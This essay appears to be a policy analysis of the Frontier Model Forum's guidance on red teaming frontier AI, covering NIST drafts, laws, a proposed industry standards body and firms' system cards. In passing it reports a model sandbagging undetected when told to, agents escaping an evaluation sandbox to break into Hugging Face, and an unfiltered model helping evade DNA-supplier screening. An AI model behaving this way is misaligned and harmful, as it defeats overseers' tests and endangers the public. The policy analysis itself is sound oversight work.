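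The 2024 recommendations come closest to being instructions for firms. An assessor could check whether a firm had tested both the model and the whole system, and had tried adversarial attacks as well as ordinary use, but a firm could pass these checks with a single afternoon of testing.

The jailbreak framework does best overall, although it is a different kind of document. It could become a standard for measuring jailbreaks without requiring any firm to fix one, just as a thermometer's scale is a standard but doesn't set the temperature for storing vaccines. Different raters would first have to reach similar scores, and the Forum has not yet shown that they do.

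Upkeep is a more general weakness. As of summer 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications included no document labelled as a revised edition. The Forum usually responds to change by writing about a new subject, which gives firms more to read but leaves them to work out which parts of the older documents still apply.

### The Forum's case for flexible guidance

The Forum has a serious argument for not writing a standard yet. Its *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024) describes the science of frontier AI safety, including how to measure it, as "still relatively immature", and concludes that best practices will have to change as knowledge improves.

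A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) gave a more specific reason. (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.) The Forum compares a general-purpose model with a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. Tests for the program are fairly easy to specify because it takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer. People can ask a general-purpose model almost anything, and even its developer doesn't know in advance everything it can do, so a complete list of required tests would be very hard to write.

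A fixed test can also keep a bad measure in use. Suppose a standard had required every developer to run the biology benchmarks common in April 2025 and had treated a score below an expert's as a sign of safety. Models soon outscored experts on most such benchmarks, so developers would have had to keep running tests that could no longer offer reassurance, perhaps in place of more useful red teaming.

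Red teaming also needs shared terms. A rule requiring every firm to red-team its models would mean little if one firm used 500 fixed prompts and another hired virologists for a month. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed how much trouble the lack of shared terms can cause.

These arguments are still strong reasons not to set particular benchmarks, thresholds or hours of work, but they are much weaker reasons not to specify how a firm should plan and record a test. The best evidence for this is the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST. The draft acknowledges the same scientific problems as the Forum but is considerably more specific about red teaming.

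NIST recommends giving the red team a clearly defined task and deciding how to measure success. The developer should compare the team's skill, resources and time with those of a realistic attacker. If the attacker would have more, the developer should consider making the team's task easier, for example by giving the team extra access to the model. NIST also wants developers to consider independence when choosing testers, and to look for people whose incentives don't conflict with finding vulnerabilities.

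NIST suggests that developers record each exercise's goal, the team's expertise, and the resources, access and time it had, and summarise how far the team got and how it interpreted the outcome. None of this requires a mature science. A firm that hired two experts for an afternoon could still follow the advice, but it would have to record that, and readers could then judge whether it was enough.

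NIST's draft is voluntary too, and it allows firms to use other methods. But it suggests that they document those methods just as fully and explain why they work at least as well. The Forum asks for clear reasoning from evidence to conclusions, which is good advice, but it doesn't ask a firm to compare its method with the one it rejected.

That the science is immature is also a reason to revise guidance often. If methods are changing too fast for a standard, they are probably changing too fast for recommendations to go more than two years without revision. Shared terms did have to come first, but the Forum has more than one definition of red teaming, and it could specify which one firms should follow in a short update, whatever the state of the science.

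### Did NIST follow the Forum's advice?

The Forum's guidance could still gain the force of a standard if an official body adopted it. NIST can't make its guidelines compulsory, but it can influence regulators and international standards committees. The Forum has asked NIST to change two documents on testing.

The first was NIST AI 800-1. After NIST published an initial draft in July 2024, the Forum made four main requests, which it said reflected areas of consensus in its own work. NIST released the second draft in January 2025.

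| The Forum's request | What the second draft contains |
|---|---|
| Say explicitly that developers should measure marginal risk | The scope now covers the additional risk a model introduces, "i.e., the marginal risk" |
| Explain which outside experts count, such as biologists with laboratory experience | A broader answer for biology: scientists, but also specialists in biosecurity, biodefence, law enforcement and national security |
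| Warn that publishing too much about tests could help attackers | Developers should publish as much detail as they can without creating risks to public safety |
| Distinguish models from systems | Advice to consider testing a model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a product; the glossary has no entry for "system" |

The clearest change is the emphasis on marginal risk. In the initial draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), NIST already told developers to compare a model with the other resources an attacker could use, but the draft's scope did not mention marginal risk. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's announcement of the second draft, lists this emphasis among the main updates.

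It is much harder to show that the Forum caused the change. NIST credits comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society, and its announcement doesn't name the Forum. The draft cites another US government agency and an academic paper when it introduces the concept of marginal risk. The Forum had pointed NIST to that agency's definition. The Forum probably helped, but several others made the same point.

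The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, also recommended that NIST integrate and expand on existing frameworks, including the Forum's best practices for safety evaluations. Recommendations like this are one way voluntary advice can become official, even if the Forum never calls it a standard.

NIST's glossary takes its definition of red teaming from President Biden's executive order rather than from the Forum. That definition includes the part about harmful or discriminatory outputs that the Forum had left out. NIST does not appear to have published a final version of the guidelines.

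The other document was the outline of a proposed standard for testing AI. In September 2025 the Forum asked NIST to add an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, based on practices like those in its own technical reports. It singled out the reports on capability assessments and outside testers. Less than six weeks earlier, the Forum had said that the contents of the report on outside testers were not "prescribed standards". The two positions are consistent, because a standards committee can turn a description of practice into requirements. But the request suggests that the Forum sees its reports as material for a standard, even though it doesn't present them as one.

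The Forum also wanted NIST to distinguish the tests a developer runs while building and releasing a model from those that show whether a product conforms to a standard. The two kinds of testing share some methods but have different aims. A developer's red team might spend a week following an unexpected lead, while a conformity assessor needs a procedure that another assessor could repeat. The Forum's reports deal almost entirely with developers' testing, so anyone basing a standard on them would still have to write the procedures for assessors.

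According to NIST's *Outline*, the agency planned to send the finished proposal to INCITS/AI, the US committee that contributes to international AI standards. The Forum supported taking the work to the international level. Committee members could change the text considerably, and developers could still choose whether to follow the result.

Progress has been slow. In July 2026, ANSI (2026) reported that NIST had released the first draft from this programme, but that draft was about documenting models and datasets. In August, NIST still listed the testing standard as a draft outline, so it is too early to know whether NIST will include the appendix.

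NIST has been writing other guidance on testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing* describes a draft on automated benchmarks, with comments open until the end of March 2026. In August the agency published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on evaluating AI in many applications. If NIST finishes these documents first, they may shape official testing practice before the Forum's proposed appendix can.

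### How could the guidance acquire legal force?

A law can give voluntary guidance some weight by referring to it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework describing how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name the Forum, but the Forum is an obvious place to look for such practices. For instance, it has described its threshold for biological risk as an emerging industry consensus.

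This part of the law only asks for a description, so a developer could probably comply by explaining that it follows some of the Forum's recommendations and rejects others. But SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the firm behind Curlew wrote in its framework that it red-teams every model in line with the Forum's guidance, the state could enforce that promise, but it would have to establish what the promise meant. If the firm had only run 500 fixed prompts, its lawyers could cite the broad definition from 2023.

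The European Union relies less on the industry's own view of good practice. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to carry out and document adversarial testing. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply until formal European standards are ready. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups, so it was developed much more openly than the Forum's guidance.

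The code defines best practice as the methods that developers of such models accept as the best at the time, and it treats the state of the art as going further. A developer could therefore use the Forum's reports as evidence of best practice, but that might not be enough to show that its red teaming was state of the art. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way, and the European Commission can impose fines under the Act.

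Guidance can also matter in court even if no law mentions it. Suppose criminals use Curlew in an attack and the victims sue the firm for negligence. The victims have to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care, and what other firms do is evidence of what is reasonable. If the firm never tested its finished product, the victims could cite the Forum's statement that such testing is "essential". The firm would cite the guidance in its own defence if it had done everything in it.

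Such a defence wouldn't always succeed. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, a tugboat company lost barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned it about. Few tugboat companies supplied their crews with radios then, but the court still found the company negligent, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could similarly decide that reasonable red teaming requires more than AI developers have agreed to do.

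The member firms would probably gain most if the guidance became a legal benchmark, because they helped write it and much of it describes what they already do. Vague wording also tends to help a defendant. A firm can easily show that it did some "adversarial testing", and a plaintiff would struggle to prove that it did too little when the guidance sets no minimum.

A small developer can read the Forum's advice for free instead of paying consultants to invent a testing programme. But if courts came to expect controlled trials like the $1.9 million one with novices, few small companies could afford them. The public would benefit if the benchmark made careless firms test more, but would lose out if firms could use a modest benchmark to escape liability for harm that better testing would have prevented.

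Governments can avoid some of these problems by setting the duties themselves. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that Australia announced plans in November 2026 for a new AI regulator and for legal obligations on frontier developers, including third-party evaluation of models. Officials would still have to decide what counts as an adequate evaluation, and they might turn to the Forum's report on outside testers simply because it already exists.

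### The planned Standards Authority

Some of the Forum's founders seem to want something closer to a standard. In September 2026, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that OpenAI had already said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body. The three firms hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

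The template is FINRA, a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel firms that break the rules. 金融界, a Chinese financial news site, reports in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI on 14 July. Within a week, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

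The government's version stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, another Chinese article, by 李, gives the most detailed account of The Information's reporting. It reports that the White House had drafted an executive order, but the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three AI developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

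The authority would reportedly have several jobs:

| Subject | Reported plan |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Support tests by third parties |
| Incidents | Set rules for how developers report safety and security failures |
| Existing promises | Turn the firms' voluntary commitments into standards of practice |
| Auditors | Set the qualifications that independent auditors need |
| Its own testing | Undecided; a US government centre already does some of this work |
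| Enforcement | Not set out |

On paper, the plan goes well beyond what the Forum does. If it works, the authority would write requirements and approve people to check compliance, which would meet two of the tests that the Forum's documents mostly fail. But according to Stan's account of the reports, nobody has explained what would happen to a firm that broke the rules.

The biggest difference from FINRA is that the AI firms plan to run their authority without government oversight, and no US law would make a developer join. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI firm that disliked a ruling might leave, although that could embarrass it and worry its customers.

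Critics doubt that the industry should regulate itself at all. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised the idea. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. This objection is especially strong here because the planned authority would copy FINRA but, unlike FINRA, would have no public agency supervising it.

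The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July, is more open to the model but argues that its success depends on its design. One difficult choice is whom to cover. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, but the authority could include them later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry fear that it would become a barrier to entry, with three leading firms setting rules that their competitors had little chance to influence.

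李 also cites someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. This person thought that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies in response to public concern about risks. The Forum's own history gives some support to this view, since in 2023 its founders tasked it with identifying best practices and supporting standards.

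By late September, the firms were still discussing who would lead the authority. Those under consideration included Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list or settled how membership would work.

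The reports don't explain why the three firms chose not to give these powers to the Forum. One possible reason is that every member firm has a seat on the Forum's operating board, including Meta, whose chief executive opposed the government's plan. Three firms can probably agree on strict rules more easily than six. The Forum also has a small staff and no inspection experience.

The Forum would still have a role under the plan. The authority would need definitions, threat models and descriptions of good testing, which the Forum has spent three years producing. The Forum would supply much of this material, and the authority would decide which parts firms had to follow. Firms could also keep using the Forum to exchange jailbreaks in private. The authority might be less suited to that job, because a firm would be less willing to report a weakness to a body that could punish it.

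## Do member firms do what the guidance says, or more?

Nobody enforces the Forum's guidance, but outsiders can compare it with what firms report doing. When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card or safety report describing how it tested the model and what it found. These documents suggest that OpenAI, at least, does most of what the Forum recommends and sometimes more, though much of this was already normal practice when the Forum recommended it.

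### Six recommendations and three firms

Six of the Forum's recommendations are specific enough to check. It recommends that firms test a model with and without safeguards, keep low-refusal versions for testing, compare the model's results with people's, let outsiders attack it, test in several languages, and publish some test items while keeping the rest private.

The table covers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were not examined, so they may do better or worse. Anthropic's recent documents include the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The evidence on Google comes from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). OpenAI's newest document is the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), but OpenAI's jailbreak tests are easiest to follow in the *GPT-6 Astra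 System Card* (September 2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) adds an outside tester's account.

Dates show how old the evidence is. "Open" means that the evidence doesn't settle the question either way.

| Recommendation | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with and without safeguards | Partly reported: one model in two versions with different safeguards (November 2026) | Open | Reported (December 2026) |
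| Keep low-refusal versions for testing | Open | Open | Reported, by SecureBio (December 2026) |
| Compare the model with people | Reported (by April 2025) | Open | Reported (by April 2025) |
| Let outsiders attack the model | Reported, for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Partly reported: independent safety testing, including for CBRN risks (October 2026) | Reported (September 2026) |
| Test in several languages | Open | Open | Open |
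| Publish some test items | Not reported for chemical and biological benchmarks (spring 2025) | Not reported for the same benchmarks (spring 2025) | Not reported for the same benchmarks (spring 2025) |

A firm may have followed a practice that its report doesn't mention. For example, it may have tested its model in ten languages without saying so, or kept a result private because it would help attackers, as the Forum advises. Google's report has sections on elicitation and on whether the model recognises tests or deliberately does badly on them, so the company's open cells are not a sign of weaker testing.

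"Reported" means only that a firm or its tester described the practice, so a firm could get that mark for a very small test.

### What a test without safeguards can find

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates why the Forum wants firms to test both the model and the whole system. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public release. SecureBio tested several versions of the same trained model. Some had all the safeguards customers would encounter, one had its biological filters switched off, and a "railfree" version had neither the filters nor the model's own biological safeguards.

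One test asked for help in getting around the safety screening that DNA suppliers do. The versions with full safeguards always refused, but an early version with the filters off rarely did, so the filters had been hiding a weakness in the model itself. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test, even without the filters.

A firm that tested only the finished product would have missed this. The case is also strong evidence that outside testing can lead a firm to change a model before releasing it. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI fixed the underlying problem, because a model can learn to refuse one set of requests and still answer similar ones. SecureBio would need to test the model with new questions to check whether the problem remains.

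The whole exercise took 18 days, from first access to final report. That is close to the Forum's upper estimate for a bottleneck assessment.

### Where firms go beyond the guidance

The Forum has never said how many attempts a simulated attacker should get. OpenAI reports some of its jailbreak results by number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help on every attempt, which is a much stricter measure than an average score.

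OpenAI's figures for prompt injection show how much the difference matters. In its internal tests of instructions hidden in outside material, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23 per cent to 99.79 per cent. Both figures sound high. But if each attempt were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would get through at least once with a probability of:

- 1 − 0.9623¹⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent, at the old rate
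- 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰, or about 19 per cent, at the new rate

Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from failures and some attacks will never work. Still, the calculation shows that the improvement is large and that a patient attacker might succeed anyway. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated red-teaming tools, also tested the model's resistance to prompt injection for OpenAI. Three months earlier, the Forum still listed adversarial testing of agents among its open research questions.

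OpenAI is also clearer than the Forum about fixed lists of prompts. It runs a set of hostile prompts much like the 500 in the earlier example, calls this a "static" evaluation, and reports it separately from attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Half of the fixed prompts come from an attacking program that OpenAI did not use to produce training data, so the model is less likely to do well only because it has learned one program's patterns of attack.

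The Forum's April 2025 report treated deliberate underperformance mostly as a future problem, and practice has moved ahead of it here too. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to do badly on tests, could do so without being caught. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well people can monitor the model, and OpenAI included those tests in the model's card. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the underperformance finding, since it had little commercial reason to do so.

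Anthropic also publishes a separate argument about risk, which the Forum's testing guidance doesn't ask firms to do. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the case on misalignment into claims, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and then discusses what could make them wrong. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can look for the claim that fails. One section of the report is a review of the assessment by Claude, which can hardly count as independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

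### Where firms fall short

The clearest shortfall is in disclosure, which the Frontier Model Forum had recommended since July 2024. The reports that Reed and colleagues examined still contained no sample questions from chemical and biological benchmarks. Even one harmless question would have given readers an idea of what the scores measured.

Testing in other languages also seems to be weak across the industry. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and that suitable test data for weapons and hacking are scarce. It recommended special care with export controls, which may restrict who in another country can see a test question. Firms would need time to find native speakers with the right expertise and clear them to see the material, so a change might start to appear in reports from autumn 2026.

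The Frontier Model Forum had also advised firms to use sandboxes, which are isolated test environments with strict limits on outside access. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face.

That same month, FAR.AI published a comparison of four flagship models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. It broke both Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, and Grok 4.5, whose developer is not a Forum member, for under $300 each.

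So one member's model was far easier to break than those of two others, although all three firms help write the guidance and exchange jailbreaks. FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that already had a defence. If that is right, the Forum's exchange had not spread the best defences to all its members by July.

The result doesn't show that Google ignored the Forum's advice. The Forum sets no pass mark, so Google could have run every recommended test, found the weaknesses and released the model anyway.

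FAR.AI tested only four models and assumed an attacker who made little effort. A more skilled attacker would probably do better, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Fable 5. FAR.AI is also a grantee of the AI Safety Fund, but favouritism probably doesn't explain its findings, since Google, one of the fund's donors, got a harsh result. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the release of a newer Google model on 10 November, so the July figures may not describe Google's current safeguards.

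### Which came first, the practice or the text?

If firms already did something when the Forum recommended it, the recommendation was a description. If they started afterwards, it may have worked as a standard. If they were already doing more, it was at most a floor. The dates help to separate these possibilities:

| Recommendation | The Forum's text | What firms were doing before |
|---|---|---|
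| Test with and without safeguards | July 2024 | Microsoft had tested both the raw GPT-4 and its own product |
| Keep low-refusal versions | April 2025 | Some developers already did so, according to the Forum |
| Compare the model with people | April 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic had published such comparisons |
| Let outsiders attack the model | August 2025 | OpenAI had used outside red teams since 2022 |
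| Test in several languages | July 2026 | Little, especially for weapons and hacking |
| Publish some test items | July 2024 | OpenAI had published a few examples from its GPT-4 red teaming |

The recommendations in the first four rows seem to describe what member firms already do. The Frontier Model Forum more or less confirms this for its April 2025 report, which draws on the safety frameworks that all six members had already published. The report's examples of comparing models with people are an OpenAI test of virology troubleshooting and an Anthropic test of knowledge about biological weapons, both from existing system cards.

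OpenAI began using outside red teaming for major releases in 2022, a year before the Forum's launch, starting with the image generator DALL-E 2, according to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. They also give more practical detail than the Forum had published by then. They compare four kinds of access, from an early model without safeguards to the finished product, and explain what each can miss. For instance, a very early model may be so hard to use that testers underestimate what the final one will do. They also tell testers to record each prompt and answer, rate the risk and explain the rating.

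A firm with less experience could still learn about OpenAI's methods from the Forum's description, and may take it more seriously than a competitor's. But crediting the Forum with tests that its members had been running for years would be a mistake.

The recommendations on languages and test items are the best places to see whether the guidance changes what firms do, because they go beyond what most firms were already doing. Firms had shown little improvement on test items by spring 2025, at least for chemical and biological benchmarks. The language brief is five months old, so it is too early to judge its effect. A fair check would be whether system cards in 2027 give separate results for each language.

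There is also some evidence that the guidance is a floor, meaning a minimum that every member meets, since OpenAI and Anthropic go beyond it in several ways. This is unproven, because the table still has open cells and three firms were not examined.

Firms that explain why they changed their testing may cite something other than the Forum. OpenAI says it introduced strict controls on training and evaluations after the Hugging Face incident, to address vulnerabilities the incident had exposed. The incident seems to have prompted changes that the Forum's advice on sandboxes had not. OpenAI also says its own Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for using Astra inside the company.

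### A precedent from the chemical industry

Researchers have studied a similar programme in the chemical industry for much longer. In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's US trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes, and made it a condition of membership. In its early years the programme had no independent checks and no explicit penalties for firms that ignored the codes.

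King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They followed thousands of US chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic chemical releases that plants had to report to a public register. They weighted the releases by how toxic each chemical was and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members and, if anything, improved more slowly.

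Because firms choose whether to join, members may look worse for reasons unrelated to the programme, for example if struggling firms join to repair their reputations. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data up to 2001. They still estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants.

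*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, reached a much more favourable result for safety, estimating that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the firm's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. The trade association also strengthened the programme in the 2000s by requiring independent certification, so the early results don't describe its present form.

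If the same pattern holds for AI, the Forum's members should be quickest to follow advice that protects them from expensive or embarrassing failures. They would be slower to publish test questions, because publishing them mainly helps outsiders. The evidence on disclosure fits this, but it is only one case.

The Forum compares unfavourably with Responsible Care in one respect, because its members don't have to follow its guidance, while chemical firms had to adopt the codes to stay in their association. But six firms can watch each other much more easily than the chemical association's far larger membership could. Amazon's researchers, for example, reported a jailbreak of Anthropic's model. AI developers also have a direct interest in fixing jailbreaks, since a serious one can lead a government to restrict the product, as happened to Anthropic in June.

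### What the evidence can't settle

No study isolates the Forum's effect on red teaming. A good study would compare members with non-members, using the same measure, before and after the Forum published its advice, as the chemical researchers did with pollution. But there is no comparable register of how well AI developers test their models, and because the Forum has only six members, one unusual firm could change the result.

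The Forum's entry rules would also distort a simple comparison between members and other developers. Applicants already need a safety record, so members might test better even if the Forum had never published any guidance.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. The Forum has six members, so at least half of those companies were non-members. These non-members may have read the Forum's briefs, but they may also have been responding to the Seoul commitments, new laws in California and Europe, or customers who wanted reassurance.

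FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models appear. If it tests the same developers for several years, researchers can see whether weaker members catch up with stronger ones, and whether they do so faster than firms outside the Forum. The leaderboard measures only safeguards, so it cannot show whether a firm has properly tested its model's dangerous abilities.
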